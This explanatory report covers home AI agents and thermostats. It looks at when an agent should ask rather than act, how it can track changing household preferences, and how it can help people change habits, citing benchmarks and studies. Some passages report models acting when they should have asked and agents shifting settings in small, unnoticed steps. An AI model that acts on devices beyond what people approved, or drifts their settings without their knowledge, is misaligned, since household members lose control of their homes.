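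| Product and setting | What the software does | Closest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Smart Schedule: Automatic | Changes the schedule and sends a notification | Act and notify |
| Nest Smart Schedule: Suggestions | Proposes a change to accept or reject | Ask first |
| Nest Smart Schedule: Off | Leaves the schedule alone | Do nothing |
| Alexa Hunches: suggestions | Proposes an action | Ask first |
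| Alexa Hunches: automatic actions | Controls devices without a request | Act |

Nest suggests changes to the schedule, so one answer can apply to many evenings. But users can only accept or reject a suggested change, not choose a third option, such as 20 °C. If someone has turned off push notifications, the suggestion stays in the app's inbox and may go unanswered for weeks.

Nest's setting covers the whole schedule, while Alexa's users can choose automatic actions separately for lights, for plugs and switches, and for groups of devices. Separate permissions fit Horvitz's rule better, because mistakes do more harm with some devices than with others. But the type of device is only a rough guide to that harm, since a smart plug might control a lamp or the heater in a tropical fish tank.

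Amazon introduced automatic Hunches with fairly safe actions. *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (Grossman, 2020) gave examples such as turning off lights when everyone seemed to be out and setting a thermostat to the customer's preferred temperature for sleeping. The customer had chosen that temperature, so Alexa had to infer only whether they were asleep, which is much easier than inferring whether they endorse a habit. Amazon also gave thermostat makers a way to prevent Alexa and the thermostat's own schedule from both controlling the temperature.

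Newer assistants can draw on more information. According to *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026), a German news report, Amazon's Alexa+ will recognise recurring routines. Bonnett (2026), in *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*, describes a memory for details people have mentioned and simpler ways to set up automations. Diaz (2026), in *Gemini gets better memory*, reports that Google's Gemini assistant for the home gained better conversational memory and guidance on automations in July.

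These features could make asking more useful, since an assistant that remembers Mara's wish to save gas could mention it when it proposes a schedule. They also make it easier to permanently automate a routine she has never examined.

### Can language models tell when to ask?

Assistants built on language models must also decide whether they understand a request well enough to carry it out. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. Of these, 150 were vague requests, such as "the room is too dark" or "use the oven to heat up my lunch", which doesn't say for how long. The models had instructions to act if the context pointed to a single reasonable action, and otherwise to ask.

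Each model took the test in two ways. In one, it received a full description of the home and had to reply at once. In the other, it began with a list of rooms and devices and could look up more before acting. Looking things up improved results on vague requests for 12 of the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 72.7% to 92.0%. An agent should therefore look up what it can before interrupting anyone.

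The researchers also counted how often four models that had to reply at once asked a needless question, and how often they acted when they should have asked. The last two columns below apply the invented penalties from earlier, with 0.3 for each needless question and either 4 or 0.5 for each time a model acted when it should have asked.

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked | Total cost if a wrong act costs 4 | Total cost if a wrong act costs 0.5 |
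|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 | 137.9 | 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 | 188.2 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 | 118.0 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 | 129.5 | 38.5 |

GPT-5.4 asked too often, but it would be the best of the four models if every device were a door lock. If every device were a lamp, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be best, closely followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted too readily. These totals probably overstate the harm of acting without asking, since a model will sometimes guess correctly. Still, a model's overall success rate is a poor guide to whether it asks often enough for a particular device.

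The instructions in *SMH-Bench* also did not consider how serious a mistake would be. They told a model to ask for clarification when a request had two reasonable meanings, even if both were harmless, and to act when it had only one, even if the action was risky. These rules addressed only what a request meant, but a person can clearly request something they don't endorse. For example, "Play the next episode" has one meaning at half past eleven at night, whether or not Ines will regret it in the morning.

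### Remembering how much someone wants to be asked

People differ in how much they mind being asked questions. Joel might enjoy being asked about the heating, while Mara might find a second question in one week unbearable. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants could learn such preferences from people's reactions.

One study used four simulated users, based on characters from television comedies, and gave each one preferences about matters such as when assistants should act alone, contact them unprompted or ask for missing information. The assistants helped each user through 99 sessions of work and personal tasks over four simulated months. The users didn't state these preferences directly but reacted when the assistants did something they disliked. In later tests, the assistants had to choose among several ways of handling a task.

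Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time, and assistants with no memory averaged 49.6%. Three memory systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. A fourth kept a running file of notes, which the assistant read in full each time, and reached 59.2%.

The searches tended to find what had happened but miss how the user felt about it. In one case, a search system found an unprompted reminder but not the user's objection to it, so the assistant wrongly concluded that the user wanted frequent contact. A household assistant could similarly retrieve last Tuesday's mention of the heating but not Mara's request to stop asking about it.

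Assistants with the file of notes made a different mistake: they often applied a preference from one setting to another. When some users wanted one thing at work and another in their personal lives, these assistants got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% with no memory. A household agent could make the same mistake if Mara said "just do it" about a lamp and the agent took that as permission to change the heating schedule.

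The assistants chose the right approach at least 96% of the time when Li and colleagues told them the correct preference. This is a strong reason to let people state how much they want to be asked about each device, instead of leaving the agent to infer it from their irritation. LookOut already let users do something similar in 1999 by setting its thresholds for asking and acting. Mara might let the agent switch lamps without asking, but want it to ask once a season about the heating and every time about the front door.

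Identifying the preference didn't always lead to the right behaviour. For the five hardest preferences, assistants that had chosen correctly behaved suitably in only 60% of cases. Some that should have asked the user for missing information asked too little and relied on assumptions. Li and colleagues used separate software to block certain actions until the user approved them. A front door lock needs the same protection, so that it can't move until Mara has answered, whatever the language model outputs.

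## Telling exceptions, lapses and lasting change apart

Even a clear answer from Mara can go out of date. She may approve 20 °C in October, have a guest to stay in November and start working from home in January, and each of these could change how the household uses the dial. The simplest way for a thermostat to keep up is a running average, which moves its estimate part of the way toward each day's setting:

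new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × today's setting

The weight w is a learning rate, which determines how quickly new evidence replaces old. Suppose the estimate is 19 °C when a guest arrives, and the home stays at 22 °C for five days. The last column of the table shows how long the thermostat would take to catch up if the household had instead decided on 22 °C for good.

| Weight on each new day | Estimate after the five-day visit | Days to come within 0.5 °C of a lasting change |
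|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.5 °C | 6 |
| 0.05 | 19.7 °C | 35 |
| 0.036 | 19.5 °C | 49 |

With a weight of 0.3, the thermostat treats the guest's preference as the household's. With 0.05, the guest has little effect, but a lasting change in the family's preference takes five weeks to register. A weight of about 0.036 limits the effect of the visit to half a degree, but a lasting change then takes seven weeks. At the end of the fifth day the two situations have produced identical readings, so no weight, and no other rule that looks only at temperatures, could respond correctly to both.

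### Keeping the explanations separate

The agent can avoid this by separating the temperature it uses tonight from its record of what the household prefers. While the guest is there, it follows the dial and heats to 22 °C. It also keeps the old entry for 19 °C and adds a new one for 22 °C, with the date, the outdoor temperature, who seemed to be home, and an end date if anyone has mentioned one. If nobody has, it gives the new entry a review date.

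Waiting is useful because passing circumstances end. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent starts out 80% sure that an unexplained jump is temporary. A temporary change has an 80% chance of continuing for another day, and a lasting one has a 98% chance, since even a settled household sometimes changes its settings. After five days at 22 °C, the probability of a lasting change is

(0.2 × 0.98⁵) / (0.2 × 0.98⁵ + 0.8 × 0.8⁵) = 41%

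It reaches 66% after ten days and 84% after fifteen. If Joel mentions that the guest is leaving on Sunday, the agent can do better than count days, because it can learn a great deal from the first few days after Sunday and almost nothing from the days before.

The AI has no reason to ask anyone during the visit, because both explanations imply 22 °C. They imply different temperatures on the first evening after the guest has gone, so the AI should ask then whether to go back to 19 °C.

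How far the agent can get without asking depends on which explanations it is comparing.

| Explanations | What in the log could separate them | When the log isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exception or lasting change | An unfamiliar phone on the Wi-Fi, a calendar entry, a return to the old setting | The circumstance lasts for months or leaves no trace |
| Exception or lapse | Signs of a passing circumstance on the nights in question and no others | Someone feels ill and doesn't mention it |
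| Habit drift or change of mind | Many small steps suggest drift, while one large step and an edited schedule suggest a decision | Someone lowers the heating a little at a time on purpose |
| Lapse or change of mind | Efforts to avoid the action, such as leaving a phone in another room | The person makes no such effort |
| Drift caused by the person or by the agent | A record of what the agent itself changed | The person is reacting to the agent |

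A lapse and a change of mind are often the hardest to tell apart. Suppose Mara turns the heating up to 22 °C every evening for a month. She may still want to burn less gas and be lapsing each time, or she may have decided that a warmer home is worth the money. The log would be the same in either case, and more evenings of data wouldn't help, so the agent has to ask her.

Software can often detect that a routine has changed. *X-BCD* (2026) describes a system that finds the dates when a home's sensor data shift, compares the routines before and after each date, and classifies them as stable, drifted, new, vanished, split or merged. These categories describe how a routine changed but not why. A routine could vanish because the resident started a new job or because they broke a leg.

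The sensors can also be wrong. *TRACE* (2026) presents software that works out what people are doing at home, partly from their usual routines. The paper acknowledges that the software can't determine whether repeated mismatches with a routine come from lasting drift, temporary variation or its own recognition errors. If the software updated the routine after every mismatch, it could build its own errors into the routine.

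### An illness that became "always"

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) shows what can happen when a system records a change but not the reason for it. In ten households, an illness temporarily changed where a resident's belongings were, and language models kept notes in three ways. A week after the illness ended, 426 notes listed an object in the place it had gone during it. Of these, 133 listed the object as "always" there, and 238 tied the location to a time of day.

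In eight further runs, the researchers told the model in one sentence that a resident was sick and staying home. All eight times, it wrote down which rooms the person's things would move to before seeing any of them move. In one run, the prediction was right for all 11 questions about those objects the next day. But the following night, the model dropped the explanation after seeing the resident in the office once. An agent with a good explanation for a change should therefore keep it until its end date or until several observations contradict it.

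### Letting old confirmations fade

A household assistant can also give each past choice its own weight. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, describe an assistant that runs on a cheap home computer and learns what people mean by vague requests such as "movie night". It proposes an action, such as switching off the lamp, and the user confirms or corrects it. The next time someone makes a similar request, the assistant looks up as many as ten similar past requests and weights each one:

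weight = similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × days since the request)

The probability of switching a device on is the weighted share of past requests that ended with the device on. A confirmation loses half its weight in about seven days.

Suppose the family watches a film every Friday. The lamp was off for three Fridays, but last week a visiting toddler was afraid of the dark and it stayed on. If all four requests were equally similar, the probability of switching the lamp on this Friday is

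0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.06) = 54%

One exception has outweighed three ordinary evenings, and adding earlier Fridays wouldn't bring the figure below 50%. For a request made every evening, it would take four evenings of a new choice to outweigh the other six of the last ten, so a guest who stays five days would still change the result. The assistant asks before acting on a vague request, so the family has a chance to correct it. But the fading rate is another learning rate, and it works well only when exceptions are short compared with the time between requests.

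Lim and colleagues tested the method on 30 invented sequences of eight requests each. In some, the preference stayed the same; in some, it changed briefly and went back; and in the rest, it changed for good. They compared the assistant with one that retrieved similar past requests and gave them to the language model to interpret.

| Measure | *AdaHome* | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a stable preference | 87.5% | 52.5% |
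| Returned to the old preference after a brief change | 80% | 10% |
| Adopted a lasting change | 100% | 30% |
| Average requests needed to adopt it | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The gains are large, and the assistant became only slightly slower to respond to real changes. The sample is tiny, though. If the three kinds of sequence were equally common, the 80% is eight sequences out of ten. The method also handles only devices that are on or off, so it couldn't yet choose between 19 and 22 °C, and no household has used it for a season.

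### Storing a preference with its conditions

Fading treats every old preference alike, but some should last for years and others should end on Sunday. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, have a language model write each preference down with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. A superseded preference is one that a newer preference has replaced. A retracted one may still be true, but the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. In Mara's home, the records might look like this:

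| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room at 19 °C | Mara's answer, 4 October | Ordinary evenings | Active |
| Living room at 22 °C | Dial turns, 3–7 November | While the guest is staying | Active |
| Bedroom at 16 °C | Mara's request last winter | Every night | Superseded by 18 °C, because of damp |
| Ines likes true-crime series | Viewing in September | Living-room player | Retracted at her request |

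The second record stops applying when the guest leaves, so it needs no correction. It can be useful again at the next visit.

Lu and colleagues tested the records on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users. One model answered 53.7% correctly with them and 48.9% with the best competing memory system. It reached 56.9% when it could read the whole history, which was about sixty times as much text. The labels for evidence, scope and status contributed little to the result, since a version trained to write the same notes without them reached 52.4%. On a separate set of shopping and travel tasks, the version without labels succeeded in all four attempts more often than the labelled one.

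A set of small, controlled tests helps explain why. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, two models using the records answered correctly in nine cases out of ten. When the user had retracted a preference, the records marked the retraction in all ten cases, but one model answered only one correctly and the other only two. One of the models also applied preferences meant for evenings with a partner to evenings alone in eight cases out of ten. Because a model can fail to follow a correct label, a household agent would do better to have ordinary software remove retracted and out-of-scope records before they reach the language model.

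Keeping outdated records of a user's preferences can be worse than keeping none. *TEPA* (2026) describes a test in which users' preferences reversed completely. After the reversal, an assistant whose memory only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one with no memory. Over the whole test, a system that checked new entries and revoked old ones succeeded 91% of the time, which was no better than having no memory. Recent feedback was apparently enough in this test, and revoking entries mainly kept old ones from doing harm.

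### How often models revive old preferences

Three larger tests measure how well current models keep up with people's changing preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users. Occasionally a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. The model must then pick the most suitable of five replies, one of which often fits the old preference.

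The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of 4,245 questions right. When models were wrong, they showed a modest but consistent bias toward the outdated reply, picking it 29% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from choosing evenly among the wrong answers. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which makes the overall scores lower than they would be in everyday use.

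A smaller test of newer models is more useful for household agents. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points over their scores with those conversations alone. Like the sentence about the sick resident, this suggests that a short explanation from the person can help more than a better search of the log.

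Searching is especially weak here because the event and the preference may have no words in common. If Mara says she now works from home, a search for "heating" won't find that remark. In *HorizonBench*, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, which is below the 22.1% expected from picking at random.

To make the simulated changes realistic, the researchers also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before an experience they had planned and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes any movement that would have happened without the experience. Since most experiences weren't followed by a change of that kind, an agent that learns of a new job should check its records rather than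 rewrite them.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could act on changing preferences when ordering deliveries, choosing restaurants and booking travel. Its 56 invented users had more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appeared, changed or disappeared between tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in about 50% of attempts and completed 34% of tasks on all four attempts. Its average success rate fell to 45% when it kept its own notes and to 43% when it searched stored records.

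Outdated information explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's true preferences, Claude models still averaged 51%. They also scored 27% on tasks that required them to notice missing information and find it, compared with 46% on the others. Similarly, a thermostat could have the right record about guests and still fail to check whether one is staying.

The clearest evidence about expired preferences comes from *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which built 200 artificial users from more than a million real actions on social media, nearly two thirds of them skips. A single skip never counted as a dislike, because the person might have been busy, but many similar skips in a short time could. The paper also separated lasting interests from short-lived ones, such as planning a cruise, and tested whether assistants brought up the short-lived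 ones after they had ended.

GPT-5.5 relied on an expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it used a compact set of notes, and in 51.4% when it searched a store of remembered facts. The rate was 37–40% for agents that searched the raw files. A search finds a past cruise because it matches a question about holidays, but the match doesn't show that the cruise is over.

Long-running interests were mostly stable. Of the 1,554 that Jiang and colleagues followed, 77% kept being reinforced, 13% faded, 8% were growing and 1% were short bursts. Bursts were rare partly because they followed only sustained interests. The records cover just 30 days, so they can't show whether a preference that fades in spring returns in autumn, as many heating preferences do.

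None of these three tests involved a home. A household agent sees far more of what people do each day than a chatbot does, which should make some changes easier to notice. But people explain much less to a thermostat, and a wrong guess about the heating affects everyone in the room. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often a home assistant would go back to an old setting, though the same kinds of mistake seem likely.

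### When the agent causes the drift

A running average can also preserve a mistake that the agent made. Suppose the guest has left, the fast-learning thermostat's estimate is 21.5 °C, and it heats the room to that temperature. If nobody touches the dial and the thermostat counts 21.5 °C as the day's setting, the new estimate is

0.7 × 21.5 + 0.3 × 21.5 = 21.5

The thermostat has been using its own output as evidence of what the family wants, so its estimate will stay there until someone objects, and the family may not have noticed.

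Agents can also change a home on purpose, in steps small enough to go unnoticed. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) reports a trial of a feature that lowered the temperatures in heating schedules over two to three weeks. The feature first lowered night-time temperatures, then made smaller cuts for times when people were home and awake. Contrary to Nest's earlier policy, it chose temperatures that owners had never set, but only for customers who had agreed to start it.

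Of 454 eligible thermostats, 368 completed the process, and most of the others dropped out because their owners switched from heating to cooling. The average scheduled temperature fell by 1.5 °F (0.8 °C), with a drop of 1.74 °F where people left the thermostat alone during the changes and 0.97 °F where they adjusted it. Half of the 368 owners answered a survey. Of those, 80% said they had decided to keep the new schedule and 9% said it was less comfortable.

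The survey makes it plausible that many owners were content. But they were volunteers who tested products for Nest, and the trial took place in March, when milder weather may have made lower settings easier to accept. Nest Labs had no comparison group and calculated the heating savings of 5–10% from a model. The new schedule could also mislead software that learns from it later. If each winter's round began from the schedule that the last one left, three rounds would lower the temperature settings by 4.5 °F (2.5 °C), and the household would appear from the log to prefer a cooler home each year.

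The University of Delaware experiment, which reset the thermostats in student rooms, did have a comparison group. Students could move their thermostats up to 3 °F above or below the building's standard setting. Nelson-Poteet lowered the default to three degrees below standard, by one degree a week in some rooms and all at once in others. The system reset these rooms to the default either twice a week or every weekday. It reset a fifth group, the comparison group, to the standard setting once and then left those rooms alone. The table shows the average settings in °F relative to the standard.

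| Rooms | Default in week 1 | Setting in week 1 | Default in week 4 | Setting in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | none | −1.44 | none | −1.71 |
| Gradual, twice a week | 0 | −1.01 | −3 | −2.86 |
| Gradual, every weekday | 0 | −0.41 | −3 | −2.91 |
| Abrupt, twice a week | −3 | −2.83 | −3 | −2.91 |
| Abrupt, every weekday | −3 | −2.86 | −3 | −2.84 |

In the first week, rooms that the system reset to zero every weekday were set about a degree warmer than the rooms it left alone. By the fourth week, they were set more than a degree cooler. An agent learning from those rooms' logs would conclude that the students had wanted warmth and then changed their minds, when the resets caused most of the change.

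Settings also fell in the rooms that weren't reset, to about 1.7 °F below standard, so the default doesn't explain the whole drop to 2.9 °F below standard in the reset rooms. After allowing for differences between the groups at the start, Nelson-Poteet estimates that the resets lowered settings by about 1.0–1.5 °F in the fourth week. Two weeks after the resets stopped, an effect of 0.8–1.1 °F remained. Some students may have grown used to the cooler rooms, and others may just have left the dial alone.

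Gradual changes didn't lead to lower settings than abrupt ones, although two earlier studies that the thesis cites found that people stayed closer to a default that moved gradually. The students' taste for cooler rooms may explain the difference, because it gave them little reason to resist a sudden drop. A household agent shouldn't assume that small steps are more acceptable just because fewer people complain about them.

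### Logging the agent's acts and holding some back

An agent first needs a record of what it did to separate its own influence from the household's. Each log entry should show whether a person, a schedule, a factory default or the agent made the change, and what the setting would have been otherwise. The thermostat can then leave its own 21.5 °C out of the average, and a media player can do the same with episodes it started automatically.

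A log like this still can't show what people would have done if the agent had left things alone. In Delaware, the untouched rooms provided that comparison. A single home has no such rooms, but the agent can compare evenings instead. Suppose it has been raising the heating to 22 °C at nine for a month, and Mara hasn't touched the dial. It could leave the heating alone on one evening in five, chosen at random, or about eight evenings out of forty. If she turns the heating up herself on seven of those eight, her routine doesn't depend on the agent. If she does so on only one, the agent has probably been heating the room when nobody wanted it to.

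The evenings have to be random, because an agent that held back only in mild weather would mistake the effect of the weather for a lack of interest. Eight evenings are too few to interpret a middling result such as four out of eight. The household should know about the arrangement and be able to exclude nights when someone is ill or the pipes might freeze.

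## Helping someone change a habit

On evenings when the agent doesn't preheat the room, Mara sits down at 19 °C and either turns up the heating or leaves it alone. On other evenings the room is already at 22 °C, so she has nothing to decide. If she is trying to use less gas, an agent that imitates her routine works against her. It recreates the old situation, with the lamp on, the room warm and the next episode ready. It also turns up the heating for her, so she has no chance to choose differently.

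Imitation also undermines early progress. Suppose Mara has turned the heating up every weekday evening and now resolves to leave it at 19 °C. In the first week, she turns it up to 22 °C on only three evenings out of five. A thermostat that repeats whatever happened on most evenings would still schedule 22 °C for nine o'clock, and from the second week it would heat the room before she sat down.

### Letting people mark what they want to change

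An agent can't tell from a log which habits someone would like to lose, but it can show people their habits and ask. Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues did this with conversational habits in *Before You Say It* (2026). Fourteen people wore a smartwatch that recorded their speech for seven to ten days, producing more than 1,000 hours of recordings in total. A language model searched the transcripts for patterns, each with a situation, a usual response and any exceptions. One person held back ideas in front of a supervisor and ended up agreeing. Another kept committing to video games when work was due. Participants reviewed some of their patterns and marked a total of 114 that they wanted to change.

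The software also used the patterns to predict how each person would respond next in a conversation, and a second model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. Predictions using the marked patterns averaged 0.86, compared with 0.61 for predictions based only on the current conversation. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because it includes only moments when the software had judged one of its own patterns relevant. Across all the conversations, the averages were 0.60 with the patterns and 0.46 without them.

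The marking is more useful to a household agent than the prediction. A thermostat or home assistant could list a few routines once a season and let each person mark them "keep", "change" or "no view". Mara might mark the nine o'clock heating "change" and the hall light "keep", even if both habits are equally automatic.

### How long a new habit takes

People often give up an old action by putting another in its place. Mara might decide to pull a blanket over her knees whenever she sits down on the sofa. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, studied how long it takes for such an action to become automatic. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action, such as eating fruit with lunch, and do it after the same cue every day for 12 weeks. Participants regularly rated how automatic the action felt, and the researchers turned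 the ratings into a score from 0 to 42. They then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

automaticity on day x = a − b × e^(−c × x)

Here a is the level at which the score stops rising, b is the total rise and c is the speed of the rise. Early repetitions raise the score the most. The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. Those 39 people took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their final level, with a range of 18 to 254. The study lasted only 84 days, so times longer than that are extrapolations.

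The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. Someone with those values would start at 5 points, reach about 26 after four weeks and 33 after 66 days. So after a month, Mara's blanket would probably still take some effort.

Lally and colleagues also examined 140 occasions when someone missed a day after doing the action three days in a row. The score fell by an average of 0.29 points. When people resumed the next day and rated the action again, the score was 0.55 points higher than before the miss, compared with a rise of 0.79 over three days without one. A single miss made little difference. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* also found that pauses, mostly of one day, didn't predict how automatic a new habit became. An agent should therefore let one override pass without comment. Longer gaps may matter more, since Lally and colleagues cite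 a study in which people who missed a whole week of exercise were less likely to continue.

In the University of Surrey's *Does it really take 66 days to form a habit?*, Lally rejects the popular rule that a habit takes 66 days to form and stresses how much people varied. De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues, in *The Shape of Habits*, criticise the small sample behind the 66-day figure and describe a replication at four sites that aimed to recruit 800 people. In *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), Singh, Murphy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, only four of which reported how long habits took to form. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days, and in one of the four studies only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit when done in the morning and 154 days when done in the evening.

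The review's figures are a rough guide to how long using the blanket might take to become automatic. They don't show how long the sofa would keep prompting Mara to reach for the dial, because the review excluded attempts to stop doing something.

### Cues and if-then plans

The cue is the first thing to change. Habits weaken in new surroundings, as Bouton found with animals, and form more readily in constant ones. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* compared people who practised a new habit in a stable setting with people whose setting varied, and found that the stable setting increased both automaticity and goal attainment. A household agent can use both effects. It can disrupt the old cue by no longer preheating the room and no longer turning on the television when someone sits down. It can also provide a steady new cue, such as turning on the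 reading lamp at nine on evenings that Mara has set aside for a book. The agent can't move the sofa, so Mara may have to sit somewhere else for a while.

An if-then plan links a situation to an action in advance, for example "If I sit down and feel cold, then I'll take the blanket." Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, explain that such a plan makes the situation easier to notice and ties the action to it, so the person doesn't have to decide again in the moment. The situation triggers the action, as it does with a habit, but the plan doesn't take weeks of repetition to form.

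In one experiment, everyone had the goal of collecting a food coupon on the way to a cafeteria. Of those who also planned when, where and how to do it, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. The planners had also been quicker to recognise words describing the place in their plan, and this statistically explained much of their advantage. A meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants found that plans improved goal attainment by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Most of the comparison groups had set themselves the same goal, so the benefit came from the plan. Strengthening people's commitment to a goal had about half that effect on what they did.

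Collecting a coupon is a new action that doesn't compete with an old habit, so Mara should probably expect a smaller effect. Her if-then plan also needs to name the right cue. If she turns up the heating when Joel complains, a plan for when she feels cold won't help.

A lapse can help someone make a better plan. In *Breaking Negative Cycles* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026), 20 people kept a spoken journal of regrets and wishes for 15 days. They imagined what they could have done differently and turned those alternatives into if-then plans. They became better at varying how they coped with difficulties, and those who received more structured prompts carried out more of their plans. Everyone used the journaling system, so some of the improvement might have happened without it. If Mara has agreed, a home assistant could ask her the morning after a lapse what she might do next time.

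### Delays and reminders

A delay gives an impulse time to pass. The closest evidence comes from the autoplay experiment, where a slightly longer gap between episodes was apparently enough to reduce viewing. When Mara turns the dial, a thermostat could wait two minutes before responding and display the goal she set. This would help if she turned the dial out of habit, prompted by the sofa. If she is cold, she will still be cold two minutes later, and the delay will only annoy her.

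A reminder instead draws a person's attention to the habit. Seven of the smartwatch participants discussed their patterns again a few months after the review, and several said that seeing the patterns had made them more self-aware and sometimes helped them begin to change. A common difficulty was noticing a pattern early enough to stop it. Some wanted private reminders from a device, which one person expected to feel "less judgmental" than correction by someone else. Another worried that a mistimed reminder could miss the context or weaken their control. The study didn't send any reminders, so it didn't test these expectations.

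In *Not All Nudges Land*, Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026) examined what people did after real prompts. Twenty undergraduates received AI-written journal prompts based on data from their phones, and the analysis covers 369 entries over six weeks. For each entry, the researchers compared a related behaviour in the three days before and the three days after.

| Behaviour | Share of cases that improved |
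|---|---|
| Incoming text messages | 62.9% |
| Walking | 58.0% |
| Time on the phone | 48.2% |
| Outgoing text messages | 38.5% |
| Conversations at food venues | 22% |
| Time at the gym | 20.0% |
| Use of entertainment apps | 18.8% |
| Visits to fraternities and sororities | 15% |
| Cycling | 12.5% |

Mehjabin and colleagues conclude that activities that depend on other people rarely respond, while those a person can do alone vary widely. Among entries in which people wrote that they intended to change, those that preceded an improvement had a median of 45 words, compared with about 26 for the rest.

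The table is weak evidence that the prompts worked. A behaviour that merely fluctuated would "improve" about half the time, and the overall rate was 46%. Rare activities would score lower, because a student who didn't cycle in either period counted as not improving. The study also had no comparison with days without prompts. For Mara, the results suggest that a reminder would probably do little on evenings when she turns up the heating for Joel, and the low figure for entertainment apps gives little reason to rely on reminders to limit television.

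### Replacing many choices with one

Someone who wants a cooler home can resist adjusting the thermostat every evening or change its schedule once. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) tested ThermoCoach, an assistant that makes changing the schedule easier. Thirty-six American households with Nest thermostats took part for 12 weeks in the summer of 2014, and all received monthly energy reports. One group programmed the thermostat by hand and another used Nest's automatic features. The third, with 13 homes, also programmed by hand but received recommendations from ThermoCoach in August.

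ThermoCoach used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to learn when each home was usually empty. It then emailed each household its current schedule and three alternatives, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a forecast of how comfort would change. People could activate an alternative with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

The ThermoCoach group, whose assistant offered people a choice, saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group with automatic features that learned from people's adjustments. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule. Six of those eight had previously kept the same temperature all day, while none of the nine homes in the other groups that had also done so changed. The percentages are rough because the study had so few homes, and it covered air conditioning, not heating.

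The email seems to have worked partly by correcting beliefs. One man, Jim, had grown up thinking that a constant temperature used the least energy, and the mildest alternative gave him a safe way to test that. Other people had good reasons to refuse. One woman vetoed a warmer bedroom because she was having hot flushes, and another kept rabbits, for which the suggested 87 °F (31 °C) was far too hot.

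An agent that helps someone change a habit should be careful how it interprets overrides. A participant called Liz accepted a schedule that she thought suited her, without realising that it included a setting of 83 °F (28 °C). Whenever she noticed that figure on the thermostat, she turned it down, unaware that the schedule was the cause. Her overrides were neither lapses nor a change of mind, because she had never knowingly chosen 83 °F. She suggested that ThermoCoach should detect repeated overrides and propose a more comfortable setting that still saved energy.

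### Writing down a commitment

A commitment goes further than a plan or a schedule because the person asks the agent to make a later impulse harder to follow. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which self-set time limits reduced use, is better evidence for such arrangements than the 2002 study of deadlines that was the best known for years. That study reported that people did better with a separate imposed deadline for each task than with deadlines they set themselves or a single final one (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*). Hyndman and Bisin (2026) repeated one of its experiments in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* and found that deadlines had a negligible effect. The journal retracted the 2002 study in September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, so it can no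 longer support a commitment feature in a home.

A commitment needs clear terms, since someone will probably dispute them at the very moment they apply. Mara's might look like this:

| Term | What Mara agrees |
|---|---|
| Who set it | Mara, for herself, on a Saturday morning |
| Aim | Use less gas |
| Scope | Living-room heating stays at 19 °C from eight to eleven on weekday evenings, except when someone is ill or a guest is staying |
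| What the agent may do | Stop heating the room in advance; when she turns the dial, show her aim and wait two minutes |
| What it may not do | Lock the dial, lower the temperature further or report her lapses to Joel |
| Review date | After four weeks |
| How to leave | Cancel in the app at any time, with effect from the next morning |

The agent should read the terms back to her before they take effect, and ask about exceptions while she is calm enough to think of them. It should also refuse a commitment that one adult tries to set for another.

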